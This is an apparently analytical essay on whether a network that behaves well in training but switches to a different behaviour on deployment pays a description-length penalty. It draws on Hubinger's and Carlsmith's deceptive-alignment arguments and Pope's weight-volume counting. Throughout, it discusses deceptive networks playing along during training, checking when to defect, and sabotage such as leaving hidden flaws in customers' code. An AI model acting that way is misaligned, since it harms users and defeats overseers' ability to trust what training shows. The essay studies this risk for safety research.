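# The description-length cost of conditioning on features a neural network already represents

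## Conditional clauses, description length and what a network represents

Training adjusts the weights of a neural network, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, until the outputs match a set of examples. However large the set, several rules can match every example but give different outputs on inputs unlike any in it. Which of these rules a training run produces depends on the training method's inductive bias, its tendency to favor some rules over others. An important case for AI safety is a network that behaves well throughout training and differently once people rely on it.

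Suppose a company trains an assistant on many tasks, such as fixing code, summarising contracts and answering medical questions, and the assistant ends up doing them all properly. It could have learned the unconditional rule "do the task properly", where doing the task properly is behaviour A. It could also have learned the conditional rule "do the task properly, but if deployed do B", where B is some other behaviour, such as leaving a hidden flaw in the code. The words "if deployed" are the clause, and the fact that the clause tests (the assistant is now in real use) is the condition feature, F. The branch consists of B and whatever switches it on.

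The unconditional rule returns A(x) for every input x. The conditional rule returns A(x) when the condition feature F(x) = 0 and B(x) when F(x) = 1. Training comes before deployment, so F(x) = 0 on every training example, and the two rules give the same outputs and get the same score. Only an example with F(x) = 1 could distinguish them, so adding more examples with F(x) = 0 would not help.

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, an edited talk from 2022, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argues that inductive bias alone decides between models that behave identically in training. The relevant bias here is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find the simpler of two solutions that fit the data equally well. Hubinger gives the example of a network that learns to tell blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. Colour and shape work equally well in training, but when the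 colours are swapped, the network sorts by colour. The example shows a consistent bias towards colour, but not that colour is simpler by any measure fixed beforehand. Mingard and colleagues provide somewhat better evidence. They found that randomly chosen weights implement simple functions more often than complicated ones, at least in a small network that maps strings of bits to a single bit. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reports this result second-hand in *Simplicity arguments* and says he has not looked into it in depth. He puts more trust in the argument that a solution using fewer parameters leaves more of them free for other work that earns reward.

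### Counting bits

The usual measure of simplicity in this debate is description length, the number of bits needed to specify something in a stated code, though there are others, such as the number of weights a solution occupies. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* compares three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001 2,500 times, and a one-line program can print it. The second records the tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence can print it. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s, and its description can be shorter than the sequence, but only by a fixed proportion of its length. Grünwald then applies the idea to learning, where the best hypothesis H for data D minimises L(H) + L(D|H). L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis, and L(D|H) is the number needed to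 describe the data with the hypothesis's help. For the assistant, both rules predict every training example equally well, so L(D|H) is the same and the comparison depends only on L(H).

Description lengths can be converted into probabilities. If a code assigns four items 00, 01, 10 and 11, each item takes two bits and gets probability 2^-2, or 1/4. More generally, if no codeword is the beginning of another, giving each item with a codeword of length L the weight 2^-L produces weights that sum to at most 1. They can therefore serve as a prior, a set of probabilities held before any data come in. Each additional bit halves the weight. If the conditional rule takes 10 bits more than the unconditional one, it starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight, and training doesn't change that ratio because both rules fit the training data equally well.

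The conversion also works in reverse. Every probability distribution has a corresponding code, so "simpler rules are more probable" is empty if "simpler" only means "more probable". Carlsmith calls this trivial simplicity. Grünwald similarly objects that L(H) can be large in one code and small in another for the same hypothesis, and that anyone can design a code after the fact in which the favoured answer is the single digit 1. A 2^-L prior therefore has content only if someone has fixed the code on independent grounds. Even then, it describes real networks only to the extent that training favours whatever is short in that code. It also assumes that different training runs converge on much the same solution whatever route they take. Hubinger leans slightly towards that view but considers the opposite a real possibility.

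Kolmogorov complexity removes some of the arbitrariness by using a general-purpose programming language as the code. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x and halts. For a string of 10,000 ones, Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give a loop that needs little beyond the number 10,000, which takes about 14 bits. For most strings of that length, K(x) is close to 10,000. Changing the language changes K(x) by no more than a constant that does not depend on x. This constant is negligible for very long strings, but a clause may take a few dozen bits, and a change of language could easily shift the total by more than that. Grünwald and Vitányi say that a statement of the form K(a) = b has little meaning for a single object, and Carlsmith is unsure whether the constants can be ignored in arguments about trained networks. K(x) is also uncomputable,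 meaning that no program can take an arbitrary string and return its value. Kolmogorov complexity therefore gives the argument its structure, but calculating how many bits a clause takes requires a more specific code.

The most useful part of that structure is conditional complexity, K(x|y), which is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input, not counting the length of y. Let x be 10,000 random bits and y the same string with every bit flipped. K(x) is about 10,000, while K(x|y) is only the length of an instruction to flip each bit of y, because y already contains the rest of the information needed to print x.

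In the assistant's case the free input is its world model, the part of its computation that represents facts about its surroundings, including its own situation. Write W for the world model and R for a rule. A theorem that Grünwald and Vitányi call the additivity of complexity then gives, up to a constant,

K(W, R) = K(W) + K(R|W*),

where W* is the shortest program for W. Hubinger assumes that every network able to do hard tasks needs essentially the same world model. If so, K(W) appears in the bill for both rules and cancels, and what remains is the difference between the two conditional description lengths, the bits each rule needs once the world model is in place. The 2^-L prior carries over as well. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) sets out a version in which the machine has an extra read-only tape holding y, and each program p that prints x from y contributes weight 2^-|p|, where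 |p| is its length. Without side information, the total weight of all the programs that print x stays within a constant factor of the weight of the shortest one. This is why people who argue about simplicity usually compare the shortest description of each candidate and leave the longer ones aside.

### What it means to represent a feature

A world model shortens the description of a rule that depends on F only if the network represents F in a form that its other parts can use. Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations, which form a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the most common account, in which a feature is a direction in that space. A point has a position along thousands of directions at once, so a single layer can represent many features. A later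 layer reads a feature by multiplying the activations h by the matching entries of a vector v that points in the feature's direction and adding up the products, giving s = v·h. If v is the direction for deployment, s is high when the input shows signs of deployment and low otherwise. A neuron that computes max(0, s − t) outputs zero until s passes the threshold t, and then sends a signal onward. That neuron and its connections form about the simplest possible gate, meaning the weights that let a condition feature switch a behaviour on or off.

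The account holds better for some features than for others. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. Counterexamples count against the strong version. For instance, language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle. Many cases support the weak version. In one, researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and when they increased its activation, the model started writing about the bridge.

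The most instructive case in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on networks' internal mechanisms, is a network that other researchers trained on move records of the board game Othello. They fitted linear probes, simple readouts of the v·h kind, to its activations. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right 62 to 75 per cent of the time. Probes for whether the piece belonged to the player to move or to the opponent reached 99 per cent at the fourth layer. A slight change in the definition of the feature made the difference. "The network represents deployment" could likewise be true of one definition of deployment and false of a similar one, and a clause adds little description length only if it tests the definition that the network represents. Barez, Wu and colleagues also urge care in drawing conclusions from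 the mere presence of information in a network. The researcher adds the probe, so its success does not show whether the network's own later layers read the same direction.

### The parts of the price

An assistant can change its behaviour on deployment without containing a conditional clause. Hubinger describes a network with a single long-term goal, such as obtaining gold coins, and an understanding of how training works. During training, planning for that goal leads to good performance on the tasks, because good performance lets the goal survive. Later, the same goal leads to different actions. Hubinger names this type after Blaise Pascal, using an analogy he credits to Buck Shlegeris, of a man who follows the Bible to the letter only to stay out of hell. The weights of such a network do not contain "if deployed, do B". The switch arises in the activations each time, as the network reasons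 about one unconditional goal. Hubinger concludes that the network is slower to run but no more complex to specify, while Carlsmith thinks that reasoning about when to defect may need parameters of its own. Their disagreement is about the complexity of goals and of the reasoning that serves them. The question of how much description length a clause adds applies to the other kind of network, whose weights store a test of F and an alternative behaviour that the test switches on.

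For that network the extra description length divides into three parts:

1. Computing the condition feature. Something has to work out from an input whether the assistant is in deployment. From scratch this would be a large program, with knowledge of how companies test and release AI systems, what real users write and how staged tasks differ from genuine ones.
2. Connecting the feature to behaviour. This takes a pointer, a short specification that picks out something already represented instead of describing it again, and a gate. Under a fixed-length code, picking one feature out of a million costs about 20 bits. The gate adds its threshold and the place where its signal acts.
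3. Specifying B. "Stop answering" is short. "Leave a flaw that a reviewer will miss" is very long if the description has to start from nothing, and may be short for an assistant that has already learned about such flaws in order to repair them.

The sum leaves out the description length of A because both rules include A. The sum is also an upper bound, since a description may share material between the parts, and some codes make this sharing easier than others. In the gate above, for example, the pointer is the vector v. Written as a list of numbers, v has one entry for every neuron in the layer, which means thousands of entries in a large model. Its description is short only in a code that can refer to a direction the network already uses.

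If a capable world model W already computes F, the first part, K(F|W), is close to zero, however complex the notion of deployment is. The disagreement is over the other two parts. One view is that they are so small that the clause adds almost nothing to the description length. The other is that the pointer, the gate and B all take bits that the unconditional rule doesn't need, and that these bits never improve the fit to any training example. To some extent, the two sides could agree on the number of bits and still disagree about what it means. Thirty bits is a tiny fraction of the description of a network with a trillion weights, but under the 2^-L prior it makes the conditional rule about a billion times less probable than the unconditional one.

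## The case that the clause is nearly free

The argument is that a capable network computes the condition feature whichever rule it follows, so the clause adds only a pointer to that feature, a gate and the behaviour B, which together take very few bits. If this is right, the complexity of the condition hardly matters, and "if deployed" adds about as much description length as "if the message is in French".

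Most of this argument comes from a debate in which Hubinger and Carlsmith asked which goal a trained network would end up pursuing. Neither asked which condition its behaviour would depend on, and their reasoning applies to that question only with an extra premise about the gate.

### One world model for every candidate

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger pictures a network as three pieces: the world model, an optimisation procedure that finds ways of achieving a goal in the world, and an objective, which is the goal itself. The description length of the whole is then roughly

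L(network) = L(world model) + L(optimisation procedure) + L(objective).

He compares networks that all perform perfectly in training but for different reasons. An internally aligned network has the training objective written into its weights. A corrigibly aligned network has only a pointer, such as "whatever this person wants", and uses its world model to find out what that is. A deceptively aligned network is the Pascal type, which does well in training only to serve a long-term goal of its own. The world model cancels out of the comparison, as before, and so does the optimisation procedure, because all of these networks have to plan, so only the objective makes a difference.

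An internally aligned network needs enough bits to state the whole training objective. A corrigibly aligned one needs enough to identify a source that always leads to the right objective. Any long-term goal works for a deceptively aligned network, so it needs only enough bits to state the shortest such goal, however complicated the training objective becomes. Hubinger concludes that the deceptive network is the simplest when the training objective is complicated. He doubts that real networks divide neatly into three pieces, but he expects the conclusions to hold more widely.

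Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) rely on the same cancellation in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They compare five ways a capable language model might work internally, including as a plain predictor of text and as a deceptive agent seeking power. They leave the world model out of the comparison because it is effectively the same in all five.

The cancellation depends on the demanding assumption that training will correct networks' mistakes until only those that fully understand what their trainers want still score well. Hubinger describes this as an assumption about what future training will achieve. He illustrates it with an experiment in which researchers trained a network to collect a gold coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of the screen, and the network learned to go right. Moving the coin around would correct that mistake, and Hubinger imagines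 corrections of this kind continuing.

For a clause to be nearly free, the understanding that networks share has to include the feature the clause conditions on. Two networks might represent the same physics and programming languages while only one of them has any representation of its own deployment. Hubinger gives several reasons why capable networks would all have one. A language model that predicts machine learning papers needs to represent how training works. A system that acts in the world needs a representation of what and where it is in order to plan. If it also explores, it will come across facts about the process that is training it. In *Making inner alignment as easy as possible*, the forum version of one part of the 2023 work, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues add that such information helps a model predict how AI companies behave, how people selected its training text, and what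 its own outputs look like when they appear in that text.

They also think this knowledge helps only slightly with predicting text but can matter more once reinforcement learning begins, when a system acts and receives rewards. The cancellation is therefore most plausible for systems trained to carry out tasks, such as the assistant in the running example. A small network that sorts blue shapes from red ones doesn't need the concept of deployment. It would have to learn the whole concept just to have the clause, so the clause would add a lot to the description length.

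### Complexity given a good world model

Hubinger and colleagues say in the 2023 work that the relevant notion of complexity is roughly "description complexity given a good world model", because deceptive and aligned networks both need a good world model to predict well. Carlsmith reports this accurately, taking them to mean that a goal's absolute complexity doesn't matter, only its complexity once a good world model is in place. In the notation used earlier, this means comparing values of K(R|W*) instead of K(R). We know from this principle which bits to count but not how many there are, because the original says "roughly" and neither text fixes a code.

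To predict the next word of a legal judgment or a chemistry paper, a language model needs an enormous amount of knowledge. Nearly all of it is knowledge about the world and belongs in the world model. Once it is there, Hubinger and colleagues consider the remaining instruction, to make the prediction error as small as possible, almost trivial to encode. A condition like "this is deployment" could also have a much shorter description if the world model already computes it.

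Hubinger and colleagues think some goals, such as "satisfy human preferences", remain complex even for a network with a perfect world model, because something still has to specify how to compute human preferences from basic facts about reality. A pointer is shorter than a full statement of the preferences, but describing where they are in the world model could still take many bits. Even the prediction goal has to specify which source of data to predict, including in odd cases such as a world with several possible sources or with no people left to collect the data. *Sticky goals* (Hubinger, 2022) makes the related claim that a pointer to the training objective becomes harder to create as the objective becomes more complex.

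Carlsmith starts from the same principle and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He finds it very plausible that a network that already has a concept needs extremely few extra parameters to pursue what the concept refers to. Training might be able to reuse many of the parameters that represent the concept to guide behaviour as well. He compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese aesthetic ideal of imperfect, impermanent and incomplete beauty. Wabi-sabi probably takes more parameters to represent, but Carlsmith sees no obvious reason why a network that has learned both concepts should need more parameters to pursue wabi-sabi than to pursue pleasure. The instruction is "go for that" in either case, and only what "that" refers to changes.

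The two positions differ mainly over what the world model contains. If human preferences are a ready-made feature, the pointer only has to locate it, but if the world model holds only basic facts from which one could compute human preferences, the pointer has to include the method for computing them. Similarly, a network may have a single direction that is high in deployment and low in training, which a clause can use as it stands. Or it may represent the date, the style of the user's message and the signs of a staged task without combining them into a judgement about deployment. A clause would then need a longer description to specify the combination. The case for a nearly free clause therefore requires the network to compute F already, not just to represent the information needed to compute it.

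### Carlsmith's two estimates

Carlsmith tries to put numbers on these costs. One estimate concerns the number of parameters a network needs to represent a concept at all. He takes a model with a trillion parameters, which is his rough figure for GPT-4, and supposes that at most 1 per cent of them represent concepts as complex as honesty. That makes 10 billion parameters. If the model has at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes about a million parameters:

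0.01 × 10^12 / 10^4 = 10^6.

A goal that avoided the concept of honesty and needed only one parameter would therefore save 999,999 parameters, or about one millionth of the model. Carlsmith considers the estimate quite conservative and notes that Webster's unabridged dictionary has about 500,000 words. With that many concepts, each would get only 20,000 parameters. He calls a million parameters per concept a maximum, but it is a ceiling on the average, since some concepts could take more if others took less. Dividing up the total is harder still if concepts share parameters.

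The estimate is most useful as a rough figure for how much a clause about deployment adds to the description length in the worst case. In that case, the network cannot reuse the representation it already has and has to build a second copy, which still takes up only about one millionth of the weights. The estimate doesn't apply if the network can reuse the representation. Similarly, Carlsmith himself points out that nobody expects a deceptive network to do without the concept of honesty, since it needs the concept to play along in training.

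Carlsmith's other estimate concerns the pointer. Suppose a model has 2^50 concepts, or about a million billion. Giving each of them a different string of 50 bits is enough to tell them apart, so an efficient code needs no more than 50 bits on average. If each bit takes one parameter, a pointer of average length takes at most 50 parameters. In a model with a trillion parameters this is one twenty-billionth of the total:

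50 / 10^12 = 1 / (2 × 10^10).

The assumption of 2^50 concepts is generous, since it gives the model about a thousand concepts for every parameter. But the length of an address grows only with the logarithm of the number of things it has to distinguish, so the 10,000 concepts of the earlier estimate still need addresses of 14 bits, and the 500,000 words in the dictionary need 19. Some addresses can also be longer than the average. Carlsmith considers a model that stores its concepts in a numbered list with the simplest ones first, so that pleasure might be number 15 and wabi-sabi number 125,355. Those numbers take 4 and 17 binary digits, so the pointer to wabi-sabi would be only 13 bits longer. Carlsmith doubts that anyone should rely on the picture of pointers and lists.

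How strongly these figures support the claim that the clause is nearly free depends on why training prefers simple solutions. Carlsmith favours the explanation that a simpler solution leaves parameters the network can use to get reward elsewhere. If that is right, the right measure is the fraction of the model's parameters that the clause uses. Fifty parameters out of a trillion could hardly add a noticeable amount of reward, and a million might not add much either, so the clause would be nearly free even if the network had to duplicate the concept. Under the 2^-L prior, however, a 50-bit clause is short but not nearly free, because 50 extra bits make a rule about a million billion times less probable. A million extra bits would practically rule it out.

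### From goals to conditions

The argument about representation applies however the network uses a concept. Suppose a model has a feature that is high when it is in deployment. Other parts of the model might read that feature to predict what a user will write next, to seek out deployment as a goal, or to switch from one behaviour to another. The model already computes the feature, so none of these uses requires specifying again how to compute it. More generally, if pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, leaves it with representations of all sorts of high-level facts, then anything built from those facts should need little further description. Carlsmith describes a goal of this kind as "go for that", and a condition could be specified just as briefly, as "if that".

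A condition, however, adds parts to a network's description that a change of goal does not. In Hubinger's decomposition, every network has an objective, and the comparison is between different contents for the same slot. Whatever connects the objective to the network's actions is part of the optimisation procedure and cancels out, so Carlsmith's 50 parameters are an upper limit on how much longer one pointer is than another. A network with the unconditional rule has no pointer to F and no slot for one, so the conditional rule has to add the whole pointer and a gate that lets the feature change what the network does. Unlike the argument about goals, the argument about conditions therefore needs the premise that a gate adds little description length.

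The simplest gate, a single neuron, makes that premise plausible. Between layers of 10,000 neurons, it needs 10,000 incoming weights, 10,000 outgoing weights and a threshold. Written out in full, with no code for referring to existing directions, that is about 20,000 parameters, or one fifty-millionth of a trillion-parameter model. With such a code, the description is far shorter. Besides the 20 bits for picking F out of a million features, the clause needs 8 bits to set the threshold to one of 256 levels and 20 to pick B out of a million behaviours the network can already produce, for a total of 48. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that the total can stay near Carlsmith's 50 bits even with a gate and a behaviour included.

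A capable assistant also makes its behaviour depend on features. It answers in French when the user writes in French, refuses some requests and grants others, and can follow a written instruction such as "if the customer is angry, apologise first". If the network has general machinery for such cases, a new clause might only need to supply that machinery with another condition and another behaviour. Both rules would then share the gate itself. Hubinger describes something similar for goals in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* When a listener asks how a pointer to the world model could form gradually, he suggests that training could develop a new circuit that uses information from the world model to select actions. In his example, however, the new circuit improves performance, so training favours it. A clause that has no effect during training offers no such improvement. The example therefore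 supports the claim that such a connection can be small, but gives no reason to expect training to create it.

The network must also be nearly able to perform behaviour B already. Hubinger and colleagues argue that because people make long-term plans, a model that predicts what people write needs machinery for predicting long-term planning, even if it uses that machinery only for prediction. They think training might repurpose the machinery relatively easily for the model's own behaviour, especially once reinforcement learning begins. But for the assistant that repairs flaws in code, recognising a flaw and producing a good one are different skills, so the clause needs additional bits for whatever part of the second skill the network lacks.

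A condition may even take fewer bits to specify than a goal, because it can be less precise. Hubinger compares a corrigibly aligned network to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees after hatching. "The first thing you see" is a very short pointer to the duckling's mother, but it fails if the first thing is a person. Whenever a goal pointer goes wrong in training, the network loses performance, and Hubinger expects that making the pointer accurate enough will take a lot of work. A clause causes no such loss if its condition stays off throughout training, so the condition can be a crude proxy for deployment, without the extra bits that would make it precise.

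Hubinger and colleagues do count bits for some things that a network could easily look up in its world model. They discuss reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on people's ratings of its answers. This could produce a model that still predicts text, but always as if a particular kind of author, such as a helpful assistant, were writing. They call this a conditional in the sense of probability theory, not an if-clause, but their accounting is still relevant. A prompt that describes the helpful author supplies the information from outside, so the model needs no bits to store it. A model that has to behave this way without the prompt must encode the information in its weights, which they think could take more bits than a simple deceptive goal. By the same accounting, a clause in the weights that makes the model behave differently in deployment always adds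 to the description of the network, even though the same instruction in a prompt would not, so the argument that the clause is nearly free can only be that this addition is small.

### Stored in the weights or worked out at run time

A dispute about what a deceptive network has to store bears on the same accounting. Hubinger's *Sticky goals* proposes experiments on whether a network keeps an old goal when further training rewards only a step towards it. In the comments, one reader objected that a deceptively aligned network also needs a pointer to the training objective to determine what to imitate. A complicated training objective would then add as much to the description of a deceptive network as to that of an aligned one, and the deceptive network's advantage would disappear.

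Hubinger replied that the deceptive network needs this pointer only in its activations, not in its weights, because it can use its world model to work out what its trainers want each time it runs. He had given the same answer to a listener at his talk.

The commenter had two further objections. First, deriving the training objective at every step might require extra machinery, and the bits for it could cancel the saving. Second, if a deceptive network has a reliable procedure for working out what its trainers want, an aligned network could have the same procedure and adopt its output as a goal, so the two would differ only in what they point at. Hubinger answered that no extra machinery is needed, because the conclusion that deception is useful follows from any general ability to plan, and knowledge of what people want is part of the world model that all the candidates share. This answers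 the first objection better than the second, which is close to Carlsmith's view that pointing at a complex concept takes few more bits than pointing at a simple one.

Part of Hubinger's reply helps with a clause about deployment. Whether the assistant is in deployment changes from one occasion to the next, but the weights do not have to store the answer. They only have to contain the computation that produces it, and the gate can read the result from the activations. If both rules need that computation for other purposes, K(F|W) is close to zero even though the network computes F again each time.

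The reply's reason for thinking deceptive networks are simpler than aligned ones does not apply to networks with a stored clause. A deceptively aligned network saves bits by deriving the trained behaviour A from its own goal instead of storing it. A network with a clause contains "do A", just as a network with the unconditional rule does, and also contains the branch. If it derived A from the goal behind B, it would be a planner with a single goal, not a network with a stored clause. Short pointers can therefore bring the conditional rule's description length close to the unconditional rule's, but not below it as long as the conditional rule's description includes that of A. This argument supports at most a near tie, which is weaker than Hubinger's conclusion about deceptive goals.

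Whether the clause is nearly free also depends heavily on the world model. In the comment thread, the commenter accepted Hubinger's position after a conversation with him, but only for a setting where simplicity alone decides the outcome and different training runs converge on the same solution. The commenter said that the world model in the weights might then be very simple, possibly little more than a model of physics, with the network doing all the hard work at run time. This suits a network that reasons from its goal to its actions, but it suits a stored clause much less well, because a bare model of physics has no feature for deployment that a gate could read. The clause would have to specify how to find companies, users and tests among the physical facts, or how to recognise the conclusion that the network is in deployment wherever it appeared in the network's reasoning. A nearly free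 clause is therefore more plausible in a network with many high-level features, each in a stable place, than in the highly compressed network for which Hubinger's reply works best.

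## The case that every added branch is penalised

People who expect a penalty on every branch can accept the estimate that an added clause takes very few bits. Carlsmith's 50 bits are a negligible share of the network, but under a 2^-L prior, where L is description length in bits, they make it 2^50 times less likely. The case for a penalty therefore only needs a reason to think that extra bits lower probability in this way.

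### A small share and long odds

Under that prior, only the difference in length between the two rules matters. Ten extra bits make the conditional rule about 1,000 times less probable, whether the rest of the network takes a thousand bits or a trillion. By contrast, the share of the network's capacity that those bits use shrinks as the network grows. For a model with a trillion weights, at Carlsmith's rate of one weight per bit, the two measures compare as follows.

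| Extra bits | Share of the weights | Odds of the conditional rule against the unconditional one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 billion | 1 to 1,024 |
| 20 | 1 in 50 billion | 1 to about 1 million |
| 50 | 1 in 20 billion | 1 to about 10^15 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 to about 10^301 |

Each measure goes with a different account of why training favours simple solutions. The share of capacity matters if simplicity helps by freeing weights for other work, which is the account Carlsmith prefers. That account assumes that the freed weights can be put to good use and that training optimises hard enough for the difference to show. Carlsmith is unsure about the second assumption, because he thinks the effect of saving 0.0001 per cent of the weights, which is 20,000 times the size of the 50-bit pointer, could easily be too small to notice next to the effect of choices such as how early to stop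 training.

The odds matter if each extra bit halves the chance that training produces a rule. Carlsmith understands Hubinger to be assuming something like this, that training selects networks in proportion to their simplicity, but he does not take it for granted. One reason to believe it is that training may work roughly like drawing weights at random and keeping the first set that fits the data. A rule's chance would then be the share of fitting weight settings that implement it. This bias towards simpler rules exists before training applies any reward, so weak optimisation would not remove it.

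Carlsmith also mentions a theoretical result, the Levin bound, that connects random weights with description length. It can be written as

P(f) ≤ 2^(-K(f) + c),

where P(f) is the probability that random weights implement the function f, and c is a constant that does not depend on f. The bound falls well short of the odds in the table. It is only a ceiling, so a function with a short description could still be rare, and two ceilings 50 bits apart do not fix the ratio between the functions beneath them. The constant could also be larger than 50. Carlsmith, who has not investigated the result, suspects that it may be close to trivial simplicity, in which "simple" only means "probable". He sees more substance in the experiments with random weights by Mingard and colleagues, who measured complexity separately, by how far a function's outputs could be compressed. Those experiments support a bias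 in the right direction. They don't establish that one bit is worth one halving.

### Counting weight settings instead of programs

In a comment on Carlsmith's report, Quintin Pope, a critic of arguments that AI systems will turn out deceptive, gives a reason for the penalty that does not depend on any programming language. He disputes the argument that deceptive networks are likely because so many different goals could motivate deception. He compares such a network to an image generator that could draw a llama in its early layers, delete it, and then draw the picture the user asked for. There are countless possible llamas and, in the same loose sense, only one network that draws the requested picture directly. The same counting argument would therefore suggest that image generators are likely to draw hidden llamas, but nobody concludes that they do.

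Pope thinks it is a mistake to count llamas instead of weight settings. If the early layers don't have to compute anything, their weights can take almost any values. If they have to draw a llama, most of those values no longer work. The variety of possible llamas restores some of the lost settings, but far fewer than the requirement to draw one rules out. More generally, every computation a network performs constrains its weights, and so reduces the volume of weight settings that implement the network.

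He applies this to deceptive networks by listing their steps. A direct solution works out how to do well in training and then does it. A deceptive one first has a goal and reasons that it needs to do well in training to achieve it, then does the same two things. The two extra steps need circuits, which are sets of weights that carry out a particular computation, and those circuits use up volume.

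Pope does not discuss stored clauses, but the argument also applies to them. Both rules need the weights that perform A and, if F is part of the world model, the weights that compute F. The conditional rule also needs weights that read F and weights that turn on B. Reusing the concept of deployment saves the volume a second copy would take, but the connection still takes up volume because its weights could have had many other values under the unconditional rule.

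How much volume the connection takes depends on how precisely its weights have to be set. The 10,000 incoming weights of a one-neuron gate, taken together, need only point somewhat in the direction of the feature, but two random directions in 10,000 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. The chance that random weights reach even a cosine of 0.1 with the feature's direction, an angle of about 84 degrees, is roughly 2^-77, which corresponds to 77 bits. If the network has a million spare neurons, any of them could serve as the gate, which reduces this to 57 bits. A cosine of 0.2 would take about 300 bits before subtracting the same 20. The volume lost to a pointer could therefore be much larger than the 20 bits it takes to pick one feature out of a million, but we can't tell how much larger without knowing how weak a connection would still work. These estimates also assume random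 weights, whereas training adjusts weights step by step, and the result need not be distributed like a random sample.

Pope expects the objection that a deceptive network's extra steps might do useful work, because having a goal could be a compact way of storing the motivation to do well in training. He replies that the circuits that carry out these steps add complexity of their own. They seem simple only if one measures the length of a program and ignores how much it computes when it runs. Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code that would reproduce the network's algorithm, whereas Carlsmith often prefers to count the parameters the network uses. Pope thinks that counting parameters gives a stronger argument against deception than Carlsmith allows.

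The objection fails for a stored clause under either measure. A deceptive goal may help produce the behaviour that training rewards, but a clause that is inactive during training produces none of it, so the network cannot offset the description length the clause adds by using it to shorten something else. The volume argument is therefore stronger against clauses than against the deceptive goals for which Pope devised it.

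Pope adds that networks should favour shallow computations over deep ones. He compares a single circuit of depth n with two parallel circuits of depth n/2 that use the same number of weights. The parallel circuits can sit at different depths relative to each other, while the parts of the single circuit have to follow one another in order. In a network of 12 layers, for example, a circuit that fills 8 consecutive layers has 5 possible starting points. Two independent circuits of 4 layers have 9 each, which gives 81 combinations. A clause is serial, because the network has to compute F before the gate can act, and the gate has to act before B can begin. If the network detects deployment only in its late layers, few layers remain for a B that takes many steps. A gate that switches on a ready-made behaviour adds only one step, so the effect on it is small.

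### Machinery for deciding when to switch

Carlsmith suggests that reasoning about when to defect may need its own parameters, and he doubts Hubinger's idea of a separate slot for the goal. He thinks the extra parameters are especially plausible if goals and reasoning are mixed together in the weights.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object more strongly to a separate goal slot. They quote Beren Millidge, who argues that completely separating a goal from the machinery that pursues it is inefficient. He says the network has to keep information irrelevant to its present goal in case another goal needs it, and cannot take shortcuts that suit one task. Belrose and Pope add that training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from reusable modules.

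The same objection applies to a general mechanism for conditions, which would let a clause be added with very few extra bits if it existed. An assistant that answers in French when the user writes in French may have one circuit for switching languages and another for refusing dangerous requests, with no common mechanism into which training could insert "if deployed". The assistant can follow new if-then instructions in a prompt, so it has some general way of handling conditions. But that mechanism gets its instructions from the prompt, and a stored clause would have to supply the instruction from the weights every time.

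Carlsmith divides a deceptive network's extra reasoning into deciding to play along in training, checking whether it is time to defect, and, optionally, sabotaging its work while people still supervise it. A network with a stored clause can skip the first step, because it has no plan that requires playing along, but it still has to do the check. Carlsmith notes that a network could store the decision to do well in training rather than keep deriving it, but may have to keep repeating the check because the answer can change.

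He also thinks the check could be hard for systems only somewhat more capable than people. He compares it to planning a crime in a surveillance state where the police keep setting traps and control much of what the suspect learns. This difficulty makes it less plausible that a clause can rely on a crude proxy for deployment. If the proxy is "the user seems to be a real customer", a developer who stages realistic customer conversations will trigger the clause during training, and those examples will count against it. To avoid this, the condition has to exclude every staged test the developer runs, so its description gets longer as the tests improve, unless the network already represents the difference between a staged customer and a real one.

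Carlsmith roughly compares the computation used by the extra reasoning with the parameters saved by a simpler goal. If a network performs fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and deciding to play along takes at least 10 of them, that decision uses about 0.1 per cent of the computation. He earlier estimated that a simpler goal saves at most 0.0001 per cent of the parameters. He concludes that the extra computation probably outweighs the saving, though he calls the calculation hazy and says it may not suit networks that reason in parallel or remember earlier conclusions. The calculation is also little help in assessing a stored clause. A gate that reads a feature the network already computes adds about one step in 10,000, or 0.01 per cent, and other parts of the network can work at the same time. The bits needed to specify such a clause therefore matter more than its running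 time.

The sceptic in *A Dialogue on Deceptive Alignment Risks* thinks it is very difficult for a network to develop circuits that robustly derive the deceptive reasoning afresh each time. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* reports that models that write out their reasoning before answering showed no traces of scheming in it during ordinary training. This was true even of a version of DeepSeek R1 whose training put no pressure on that reasoning to look harmless. These models have plenty of steps for such reasoning, so the post argues that explanations like Carlsmith's only partly account for the absence. The observation bears mainly on networks that plan their deception, because a stored clause might not appear in written reasoning at all.

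### The alternative behaviour has to come from somewhere

A pointer to F and a gate have no effect until they lead to a behaviour. Carlsmith and Pope do not separately count the bits needed to specify that behaviour, which can easily be the largest part of the description length for a stored clause.

The B that takes the fewest bits is one that the assistant already produces. The assistant refuses some requests, so the network has a signal that leads to a refusal. "If deployed, refuse" needs only a connection from F to that signal. With the illustrative figures used earlier, the branch takes 48 bits. Falling silent or ending the conversation would take about as many.

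By contrast, to leave a hidden flaw in a customer's code, the assistant has to choose a place where a flaw would matter, write code that still passes the customer's tests, and describe its work without revealing the flaw. For similar reasons, Carlsmith expects sabotage to be much harder for deceptive networks than merely playing along. A spy on the Manhattan Project could behave exactly like a loyal employee unless he had to sabotage the work.

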